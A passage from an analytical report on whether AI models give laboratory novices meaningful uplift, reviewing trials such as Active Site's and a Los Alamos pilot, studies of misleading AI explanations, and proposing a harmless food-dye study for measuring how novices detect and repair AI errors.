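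A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to tell whether the AI or the novice caused a failure. In a ten-step procedure, the AI gets each step wrong 5% of the time, and the novice carries out each step badly 5% of the time. The mistakes are independent, and any one of them ruins the experiment, so it works 36% of the time. When it fails, there is a 63% chance that the instructions contain an error and the same chance that the novice made one. Both happen in a quarter of failures. Even if the novice then corrects the instructions perfectly, she has a 40% chance of making a mistake on the next attempt. If she does, she may conclude that her correction was wrong and undo it.

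Repeating a failed experiment helps a novice work out what went wrong, because slips vary between attempts while an error in the instructions remains. If the same instructions fail three times in a row, the chance that they contain an error rises from 63% to 91%. In practice the evidence is weaker, because a novice with a bad habit repeats it every time. Each attempt can also take days, so few novices have time for many repetitions.

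### The Active Site trial

The largest test of novices in a laboratory is the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Before randomisation, everyone had four hours of training in using language models, including how to deal with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

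Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol and no help from staff beyond safety. After the dye exercise, there were four tasks:

- Cell culture. Participants thawed human cells and kept them healthy through three rounds of transfer and regrowth.
- Molecular cloning. They assembled two plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA, from ready-made fragments.
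- Virus production. They used human cells to make a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.
- RNA quantification. They measured the amount of a harmless RNA in a sample.

The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before assessment, so the assessors could not guess the arm from the order of arrival. Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials and made sure that the tasks did not fit together into a single project.

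Participants in the AI arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and, towards the end, GPT-5. The models had no safety classifiers, which block sensitive answers, so classifiers can't explain the results.

### Success rates

| Task | AI arm | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Dye exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
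| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only arm. Two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few participants succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI gives a useful amount of help with the full sequence.

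If success at each core task were independent, the rates in the table imply that about 2% of the AI arm and 1% of the internet-only arm would have completed all of them. The actual rates were higher, so the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, partly because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell culture task, where the difference between groups had a P-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions or otherwise met the attendance rules, success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested only for differences in the AI's favour, which roughly halves the P-value, and did not adjust for testing several tasks.

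After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the multiplier lies between 0.74, a modest loss, and 2.62, a large gain (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability of some benefit. A modest gain is the most reasonable reading, but they chose to pool the tasks after seeing how few people succeeded.

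Many experts had expected higher success rates. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. The 17 virologists' median forecasts were 30% and 40%, the least accurate of any group. They overestimated success in both arms, but the ratio of their medians was 1.3, close to the pooled estimate. Their main mistake was underestimating how hard novices would find the work, with or without AI.

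### Progress through the steps

Because final success rates don't show partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. Completion rates were higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. Active Site's summary of the trial gives 16 out of 17. The two figures agree if the summary counts only the 17 steps in the core tasks, which are cell culture (five steps), cloning (seven) and virus production (five), and leaves out the five in RNA quantification. The only exception in the preprint is the final step of cloning, and the summary also reports its exception there.

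The AI arm's lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. If more people in the AI arm start a task and both arms then lose the same share at each step, the AI arm will lead at every step.

The result also depends on which thresholds the researchers chose. The trial's preregistered milestone for virus production was getting more than 25% of cells to take up the supplied DNA. In the AI arm, 13.0% of participants reached it, compared with 13.2% in the internet-only arm. The AI arm was ahead at the 5% threshold used in the list of 22 steps.

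Even a real lead at the early steps is weak evidence that novices caught errors, because people can start a task or request materials even when their plan is wrong.

### The cloning task

The cloning task provides the closest evidence on AI errors. Participants received the sequences of 17 DNA fragments and of two plasmids to build. They had to work out which fragments and reagents they needed, request them, assemble the plasmids and grow them in bacteria. They could then send samples for sequencing and get results within a day.

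Hong and colleagues examined the AI arm's chat transcripts and found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that for cloning the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI arm sent its first request for materials sooner than the internet-only arm, but the two arms reached a correct request at similar rates.

The AI arm therefore lost its head start somewhere between asking for materials and asking for the right ones. Clumsy hands can't explain this, because choosing fragments involves no laboratory work. Many participants may have passed on the model's wrong choices without noticing. However, the pattern has other possible explanations:

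- Participants may have suspected that the list was wrong but been unable to find the right one. This is detection without correction.
- They may have sent a rough first guess on purpose, knowing that they could try again.
- They may have changed a correct list from the model into a wrong one, which is a false alarm.
- They may have chosen some of the materials themselves.

The internet-only arm took about as long as the AI arm to request the right materials, even though it had no AI errors to catch. At this stage, the AI's errors seem to have cancelled its speed advantage without leaving its users worse off than people searching the web.

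Sequencing gave participants another chance to find mistakes, because they had the correct target sequences to compare their product with. The AI arm did slightly better at producing at least one nearly correct plasmid (28.6% against 23.7%) but slightly worse at producing both plasmids correctly (12 people against 14), a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who also relied on an AI to design the target would not have had such a reliable check.

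Fewer than one in five people in either arm completed the task, despite good feedback. In the dye exercise, about four in five participants eventually met the full standard, although so few passed at first that Hong and colleagues relaxed the rule for moving on. The median number of attempts before success was five in the AI arm and eight in the internet-only arm. An attempt at the dye exercise is short and tests one skill, whereas a novice who learns that a plasmid is wrong may have to go back through several days of work.

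### Falling belief in the AI's help

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI arm grew less confident that the models were helping them, while those in the internet-only arm became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI arm's disappointment came from the models' limitations rather than the general difficulty of the work.

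Some of these participants may have lost confidence because they found errors. Others may have become disillusioned without identifying any wrong answers, for example because the chatbot could not show them what healthy cells look like. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. To interpret the drop in confidence as evidence that participants detected errors, we would need to know whether their trust fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

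Participants' AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high, with a 95% interval (0.71 to 2.73) wide enough to include a strong benefit.

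The result is also hard to interpret because people who are struggling tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from asking. Heavy users would receive more right and more wrong answers, so extra use might help little if they could not tell them apart.

### Could novices not recognise wrong answers?

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have recognised wrong answers. In support, they point out that trained researchers have worked productively with AI systems, perhaps because they can judge the output. But those researchers also had different tasks and often different tools.

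The trial provides one indirect test of whether knowledge helps people catch AI errors. If it does, AI access should have helped participants with more biology experience more than those with less. In cell culture, the estimated benefit was somewhat smaller for the more experienced participants, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because almost everyone in the trial was a novice and the models' instructions for cell culture were fairly good. A better test would compare experienced and inexperienced participants on cloning, where the models made more errors, but too few people completed the cloning task.

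Poor questions are another possible cause. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish could have helped a model diagnose a problem. A METR (2026) essay by one of the trial's senior authors suggests that many participants may be slow to learn how best to use AI. Four hours of general training may not have been enough. Still, the number of images participants uploaded did not predict success at cell culture.

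Poor questions and unrecognised errors can also reinforce each other. A vague question may produce a wrong list of fragments, and a participant who didn't recognise the error would have no reason to ask again more precisely.

A lack of manual skill must have caused some failures, but it explains less than one might expect. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, points out that a correct protocol can still fail if a novice can't turn it into the many small actions the work requires. However, cell culture depends heavily on skills people usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping a sample sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet-only arm still mastered it, and it showed the largest percentage-point gain from AI of any task.

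Participants had limited time for the later tasks. In the eight-week trial, it took 31 days for half of the AI arm to pass cell culture and 45 days for half of the internet-only arm. Since nobody could attempt virus production before passing cell culture, many participants had little time left for it. The AI arm's lead in virus production may therefore be due to its earlier start rather than better advice on that task. Participants could begin RNA quantification only from the 23rd session, which left at most 17 sessions.

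The likely causes of failure differ by task. Time limits probably account for much of the low success in virus production and RNA quantification. In cloning, model errors that novices did not recognise are a more plausible cause, because the models made many errors and the first obstacle required no manual skill. However, poor questions from novices could have produced those errors.

The trial did not directly measure whether participants recognized errors in the AI's guidance. Hong and colleagues do not report how many errors each participant received, which ones they doubted, or how many they corrected.

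### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory was much smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, while the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model and were encouraged to use its "deep research" mode. The work took three days, and everyone had two attempts.

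| Outcome | AI arm | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Passed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's text mentions only one internet-only participant who succeeded on the second attempt, but its results table shows two, which fits the total of three.

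The AI arm did only slightly better at every stage. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in the AI arm's favour about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical conclusions and present it mainly as a test of whether such experiments are practical.

Seven participants passed every check during the three days, most of which involved seeing whether the bacteria had grown. For two of the seven, one from each arm, the final test did not find the protein, although they had seen no visible sign of a problem before then. Healthy growth shows that the bacteria are alive, but not that they are making the right product, so an AI error that affects only the product could go unnoticed until the final test.

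When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, such as writing another prompt with them, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. Three people failed at first and then succeeded. The expert's help may have contributed as much to their success as their own ability to diagnose a problem, so it can't be counted as error correction by novices. Both arms received this help, which may have narrowed the gap between them.

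The o1 model seemed to avoid mistakes like referring to the nonexistent red button described earlier, but participants complained that its long, overly detailed answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* argues that a confidently wrong instruction can waste hours in a laboratory and make unsafe improvisation more likely.

### Studies by Anthropic and the UK government

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) is another early source on hands-on work. Hong and colleagues cite it alongside the Los Alamos pilot and research by the UK's AI Security Institute. They describe hands-on studies as rare and say they have ten or fewer participants, are short, or both. Studies that small can show how people get stuck, but they can't reliably estimate uplift.

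The institute's own findings from December 2025 sound more dramatic. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as those with only the internet. It adds that the institute found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

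These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Active Site trial. The fivefold figure is for writing a protocol, and a novice can write a good one by copying a good answer from a model, which requires neither manual skill nor the ability to detect errors. A ratio also doesn't show how common success was, since rises from 2% to 10% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

To measure uplift, we need to compare how novices do with AI and without it. In the Active Site trial, five people completed all three core tasks using only the internet.

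The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also states that AI-written protocols have proved feasible in a laboratory, and that current systems are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. If so, a novice who knows only that an experiment has failed could ask the model what went wrong, and might get better advice than a specialist would give.

A model helping a novice troubleshoot has to rely on what the novice describes or photographs. A novice who doesn't realise that a cloudy liquid or an unusual smell matters may not mention it. The model may also repeat the misconception that caused the failure. Good scores in troubleshooting tests therefore don't show that a novice and a model together would find the model's own mistake.

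### Trials with newer models

All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. Such trials are slow to organise. METR reports that the Active Site trial took a dedicated team of four more than a year, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

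After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These figures may be too low, because AI benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected. But strong benchmark scores had also led many experts to overestimate how much AI would help in the original trial.

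## How a study can measure error detection directly

To measure detection, researchers must know which guidance was wrong and how each participant responded to it. None of the main uplift studies has published both. Researchers can get this information by planting errors or by having experts look for the errors a model made on its own.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a mistake that researchers deliberately place in otherwise sound guidance. In the dye exercise, half of the participants could receive a recipe with the correct 1 millilitre of stock, and the other half a recipe with 10 millilitres. If researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute differences in the final recipes to the error. They can also measure false alarms by counting how often participants flag correct steps as wrong.

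A planted error has to be actually wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers gave clinicians faulty explanations for an AI's insulin doses without telling them the explanations were faulty. The researchers created these by randomly shuffling the reasons in the real explanations, and experts then checked that none of the results matched a plausible but rare case.

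Seeding errors is harder in a live chat, because a participant who asks a follow-up question may get a correct answer from the model. Fixed text avoids this but is less realistic. Participants may also never read the planted error, in which case avoiding it doesn't show that they detected it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and only about 70% did.

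### A trial with medical students

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when novices read convincing but false AI explanations. The study randomly assigned 111 medical students to three arms of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main hospital training. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One arm had no explanations, one had correct AI-generated explanations, and one had misleading ones.

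The misleading explanations were about as long as the correct ones and had the same format. They often had accurate premises but a false conclusion, according to Solan (2026) in *Study*, a news report on the trial. Each one supported a particular wrong option.

| Arm | Right answers | Wrong answers that matched the promoted option | Average confidence (three-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
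| Correct explanation | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations cut the odds of a right answer to about 0.36 times the odds in the arm without explanations. The gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but students given misleading explanations were about equally confident either way.

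In the misleading arm, 91% of answers were wrong and 70% of those matched the promoted option, so students chose that option about 64% of the time. They chose something else 36% of the time, and only a quarter of those answers were right. If each question had five options, random guessing among the other four would have been right just as often. Some students may have detected the error without being able to correct it, while others may have guessed.

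The arm without explanations also scored little better than chance on the five-option questions. The students in this trial had very little knowledge to check an explanation against, so the trial shows how novices behave when a task is far beyond them.

Correct explanations helped surprisingly little. If they pointed to an answer as clearly as the misleading ones did, a student who received correct explanations and believed them all should have got nearly every question right. Solan doesn't report whether they did. Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations hurt more than correct ones helped, but part of that difference may come from how the researchers wrote the two sets. The conclusion also doesn't hold for AI help in general, since AI access greatly raised novices' accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' study.

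A plausible reason can make a wrong instruction more convincing, and this is the result most likely to carry over to laboratory work. For example, an AI could correctly explain that a dye solution must be strong enough for the plate reader to measure, then wrongly conclude that the recipe needs 10 millilitres of stock. A novice who checked only the claim about the plate reader would find that it was true.

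The size of the effect probably won't carry over. Each explanation was either fully correct or fully wrong, and Solan notes that this may exaggerate the effect of real AI output, which tends to be more mixed. The students also had no experiment that could fail and alert them to an error. No student saw both correct and misleading explanations, so the trial can't show whether those who rejected false guidance would also have rejected sound guidance.

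### Labelling errors in chat logs

Researchers can study the model's own errors instead of planting them. Experts label every factual claim and instruction the model gave in participants' chats as right or wrong, and the researchers then trace each error through the participant's notes, drafts and final work. This gives the model's error rate in real use (e in the step formula) and the share of errors that reached the final work.

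Experts should label separately whether an AI's recommendation is correct and whether its explanation is correct, because a correct recommendation can come with a false explanation. Three experienced radiologists did this in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 77 people in the AI arm each sent an average of 23 prompts a day over about 37 sessions, so they received roughly 65,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, one expert would need about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to label them all once. Labelling a random 5% sample would take about 110 hours, which would be enough to estimate the error rate but not to follow every error to the end of a project.

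Tracing also cannot always establish why a participant never used a wrong instruction. She may have detected the error, forgotten the instruction or preferred to follow a video. Logs are therefore better evidence of which errors ended up in participants' work than of which ones they noticed.

### Recording an answer before and after advice

Another design records each participant's answer before and after they see the AI's advice. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports this comparison for inexperienced doctors reading children's X-rays. Without AI, they diagnosed 87.5% of patients correctly. With AI, they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one for 4.1% of patients and a right one to a wrong one for 1.5%. They therefore corrected about a third of their initial errors and abandoned just under 2% of their initial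 right answers.

These figures mainly show how well the AI helped doctors catch their own mistakes. To calculate how often doctors missed the AI's mistakes, researchers would also need to know how often the AI contradicted a doctor who was right.

A second answer can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who saw AI output changed their classification of a mammogram in 9.7% of readings and changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually becoming more confident. No comparison group read the images twice without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from a second look.

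Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also change how people use it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Asking for a first answer may therefore make participants better at detecting errors than they would normally be. The design also suits novices less well than doctors, because someone who has never made a dilution series may have no first answer to give.

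### Experts and confidence ratings

Researchers can give experts the same guidance to find out whether anyone could have caught a seeded error that novices missed. In the study that HospiMedica describes, people judged images of skin disease with help from an AI. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice, and resistance to it increased with clinical experience.

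This supports the explanation that OpenAI's experts gained more from GPT-4 partly because they could recognise its mistakes. But experts can miss errors too. The 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, yet those given deliberately flawed suggestions still scored significantly lower than those given sound ones. The number of errors an expert arm catches is therefore not an upper limit on what anyone could catch.

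Asking novices how confident they are in each step gives researchers more information than asking only whether the step is right or wrong. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were far too confident overall, but a single rating for a whole answer cannot show whether they doubted the part that was wrong. With a rating for each step, researchers can calculate how many errors a novice would catch by rechecking every step rated below 50%, or below 80%.

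### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose a novice reads 100 steps, of which 20 are wrong, and flags the ones she thinks are wrong.

| | Flags the step | Accepts the step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong steps | 10 (hits) | 10 (misses) |
| 80 right steps | 16 (false alarms) | 64 (correct acceptances) |

Her hit rate is the share of wrong steps that she flags, 10/20 = 0.50. Her false-alarm rate is the share of right steps that she flags, 16/80 = 0.20.

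Signal detection theory, as *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains, separates a person's sensitivity from their bias. Here, sensitivity is how well the novice tells wrong steps from right ones, and bias is how readily she flags anything. The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The novice's d' is 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84. Someone who flagged right and wrong steps equally often would have a d' of 0. The d in the step formula is the chance of detecting a wrong step, so it corresponds to the hit rate, not to d'.

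If a warning made this novice more suspicious, she might flag 72% of the wrong steps and 40% of the right ones. Her d' would still be 0.84. She would detect more errors, but only because she flagged more steps overall.

A high d' does not guarantee useful checking either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of AI recommendations, gives the example of a checker that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations. Its d' would be about 2.1, far better than the novice's. Researchers should therefore report both rejection rates as well as d'.

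Of the novice's 26 flags, 10 (38%) are justified. This share depends on how common errors are. If only 5% of steps were wrong and her two rates stayed the same, just 12% of her flags would be justified. A study that plants many errors to collect more data will make novices' suspicions look more reliable than they would be with a model that makes fewer errors.

z is infinite when a novice flags every error (a hit rate of 1) or raises no false alarms (a false-alarm rate of 0). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI from human chat partners, uses the standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. A novice who flags all 20 errors then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976.

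### Counting repairs separately

A flag may be right by accident. Someone who rejects the 10-millilitre recipe because she thinks the flask is the wrong shape hasn't found the error. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore counts "right-reason hits", in which the checker names what is actually wrong. A study of novices could do the same by asking participants to give a short reason with each flag.

Researchers can then compare the participant's final instructions with the guidance. Suppose all 10 of the novice's hits were for the right reason and she found working replacements for 6 of those steps. Her d is 0.5 and her f, the chance of repairing a detected error, is 0.6. Of the 16 right steps she wrongly flagged, she left 8 unchanged, replaced 4 with alternatives that also worked and spoiled 4. Her g, the chance of spoiling a right step, is 4/80, or 0.05, although her false-alarm rate is 0.20.

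With these figures, 82 of her 100 final steps are right, two more than if she had copied the guidance unchanged. If she had spoiled 8 right steps instead of 4, she would have ended with 78, two fewer than by copying.

### What could distort the results

Asking people to look for errors may make them look harder than usual. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify images of fictitious tissue by colour. The students first had to show that they could do this without help. They then classified 60 images with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was wrong about 10 of them. Students misclassified 13% of those 10 images if they had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had no information about accuracy.

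The warning didn't noticeably increase mistakes where the AI was right. However, the warned group differed significantly from the uninformed group only in the later half of the AI-assisted trials, and the AI's errors were easy to see. In a biology protocol, a warned novice may have nothing comparable to look at and may become more suspicious of every step.

Afterwards, the uninformed students estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and their estimate was closer than either informed group's. Yet they had followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often than either informed group, so knowing roughly how often a model is wrong doesn't mean that someone can recognise a particular error.

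Asking participants to check AI output does not necessarily change their performance. In the small study *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who had to judge whether an AI's list contained the right diagnosis were no more accurate than physicians who were not asked to. Because the evidence on this effect is mixed, a detection study needs a comparison group that receives the same flawed guidance without being asked to check it.

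The choice of errors matters at least as much. In Teng and colleagues' trial, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong option on the most persuasive questions, but only 42% did on the less persuasive ones. The same students could therefore look highly susceptible or fairly resistant, depending on which questions the researchers used. Real model errors are better than invented ones. *Fool Me Once?* labelled 160 real examples of AI output and selected 80 of them, which made it possible to control the share of wrong predictions without inventing any.

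Answers from the same person are not independent, because a careful novice is careful throughout. Suppose 60 novices each see 20 wrong steps and the overall hit rate is 50%. An analysis that treats the 1,200 answers as independent would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 1,200 answers contain only as much information as 250 independent ones, and the margin is about 6 points. The analysis must also account for some errors being harder to detect than others.

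Graders can also miss errors, and a novice who catches those errors will look worse at detection than she is. Suppose 4 of the novice's 16 false alarms were real errors that the graders had overlooked. Correcting the labels would change her hit rate to 14/24 and her false-alarm rate to 12/76, raising d' from 0.84 to 1.21. To guard against this, at least two experts should label each step independently, and a third should re-examine any step labeled correct that several participants flag.

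### Why the task should be harmless

To seed errors in a hazardous procedure, researchers would need a correct version of it. The results would show which mistakes people need help to fix, so publishing them could itself provide uplift. If the procedure uses harmless food dye instead, researchers can publish every instruction, error and correction, and others can check their work.

Dilution instructions are easier to check than many other laboratory instructions, so the share of errors that novices detect in a dye study would not apply directly to other laboratory work. The study can still show how novices check guidance and how much detecting errors differs from repairing them.

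Planting errors raises ethical questions even when the task is harmless. No error should affect safety, so researchers should not alter instructions about heat, electricity or cleaning products. Participants should consent in advance to possibly receiving wrong guidance, although asking for this consent mildly warns them to expect errors.

Participants also need the correct answers after the experiment, because they can keep making the planted mistakes. When Vicente and Matute turned off the simulated AI, the uninformed students still misclassified 19% of the kind of image the AI had misclassified, but only 3% of equally difficult images that it had classified correctly.

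The safeguards Hong and colleagues used would also suit a dye study. An ethics board approved their trial, and outside experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on its design and authorised its publication.

### Cost, timing and power

METR puts the cost of the trial by Hong and colleagues at $1.9 million. It estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. In its essay, METR argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, not money. It recommends in-depth trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do, alongside quicker tests of each new model.

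Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so METR considers it straightforward to add another model once participants are in place. But splitting the same participants among more models leaves fewer people using each one, which makes differences harder to detect.

Low success rates have the same effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. They recommend larger pilot studies.

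Measuring each step would help with this problem, because a novice who fails a whole task adds only one failure to the final result but may have responded to dozens of right and wrong instructions along the way. Detection can also be measured on paper in a day, without waiting weeks for cells to grow. Researchers who plant the errors already know where they are, so they avoid METR's unsolved problem of finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages.

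### A protocol with food dye

The protocol below is an untested proposal written for this report. It uses five short procedures with tartrazine dye and water, such as preparing a single dilution, preparing a dilution series and measuring the dye in a soft drink. Each procedure has 20 steps, for a total of 100.

1. Collect real errors. Researchers ask several current models for the procedures, using questions that novices have written. Chemists label the mistakes in the answers.
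2. Write two versions of every step, one right and one wrong. The wrong version comes from a model's answer where possible, and an omission counts as the wrong version of the missing step. Researchers test the procedures at the bench and keep only errors that push the result more than 5% from its target.
3. Make five booklets. Each step is wrong in one booklet and right in the other four, so every booklet contains 20 wrong steps. Novices then see the same step in both forms, and researchers can separate a hard error from a confusing step.
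4. Randomly assign 120 novices to two arms of 60, with 12 people per booklet in each arm. Both arms may search the web but not use other AI tools. The checking arm marks each step right or wrong, rates its confidence, gives a reason for each flag and writes a replacement where needed. It can also mark places where a step seems to be missing. The silent arm only writes the instructions it would follow.
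5. Give the same booklets to 15 chemists, three per booklet, who do the same work as the checking arm.
6. Show participants in the checking arm where the errors they missed are, after they have handed in their work, and ask them to repair those too.
7. Have every novice carry out one procedure from a fully correct set of instructions. This shows how often they fail through poor technique alone.

Graders score the final instructions without knowing the arm or the booklet. They judge each change together with the participant's other changes, because a participant who doubles the stock in one step might correctly compensate in the next.

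| Quantity | How to calculate it in the checking arm |
|---|---|
| d | Wrong steps flagged for the right reason, divided by all wrong steps |
| f | Detected errors with a working replacement, divided by all detected errors |
| g | Right steps that no longer work in the final version, divided by all right steps |

The silent arm, in which participants aren't asked to check, measures g and the product d·f but can't separate d from f. If participants repaired 30% of wrong steps in the checking arm and 15% in the silent arm, the request to check would have doubled the repair rate, and 15% would be the better guide to ordinary use.

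The repairs in the sixth stage show what novices could do if someone else pointed out the errors. If they can repair most errors once they know where to look, highlighting doubtful steps would help them. If they can't, they need the correct answer or more training.

When a new model appears, researchers can replace the wrong versions with that model's own mistakes and repeat the study with new participants.

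## Whether better models or AI checkers make novice detection unnecessary

Researchers could repeat the food-dye study for each new model, but its results might matter less over time. If models make very few errors, or a second AI catches most of them, novices may not need to find mistakes themselves. Researchers disagree about how likely this is.

### Three views of what will limit uplift

One view is that novices will keep getting less help from a model than it could provide because they can't judge its answers. Hong and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for their 2025 results, and Anthropic said in 2026 that users of Mythos 5 still needed expertise to get its best scientific work. Neither predicted how long this limitation would last.

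Current models still make enough mistakes for this view to be plausible. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory protocols during real work. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and the other eight earned 34.1% to 47.1%. A novice could not assume that these models' changes were complete, although a lost point is not always a fatal error.

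Zhang and colleagues argue that if models surpass people at more and more tasks, relying on them too little may become more common and more harmful. They also think that even experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably.

The step formula supports the first of these claims. If a model gets only 1% of steps wrong, a novice who repairs half of the errors must spoil less than 0.5% of the right steps for checking to help. Few novices are likely to be that careful, so most would do better to copy the answer. But errors would still matter in long plans. With a 1% error rate and no repairs, 63% of 100-step plans would fail.

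A third view, from commentary on Hong and colleagues' trial, is that risk assessments should pay more attention to people with some training. They know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. A safety threshold based on novices' success might then be reached too late. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, which fits this argument, although the two groups used different versions of GPT-4.

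One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have an expected 0.2. The two groups would pose equal risk if the average novice were 1,500 times less likely to succeed than the average biologist. The assumption that intent is equally common in both groups is only a guess, but the example shows why a low success rate among novices does not by itself mean that they pose less risk than experts.

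Trained people also need to detect errors. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans with about as many critical failures as the plans the model wrote alone. No laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists appears to have been published, so it is unclear how much better they would do in actual lab work.

### What a second AI can check

A novice who doubts a recipe can ask a second model to check it. The second model can catch some errors from the text alone. In the dye example, it can do the calculation that shows the quantity of stock is wrong. It can also detect that a procedure prepares 15 tubes but provides enough water for only 12. If it can search the web, it can compare the recipe with a published method.

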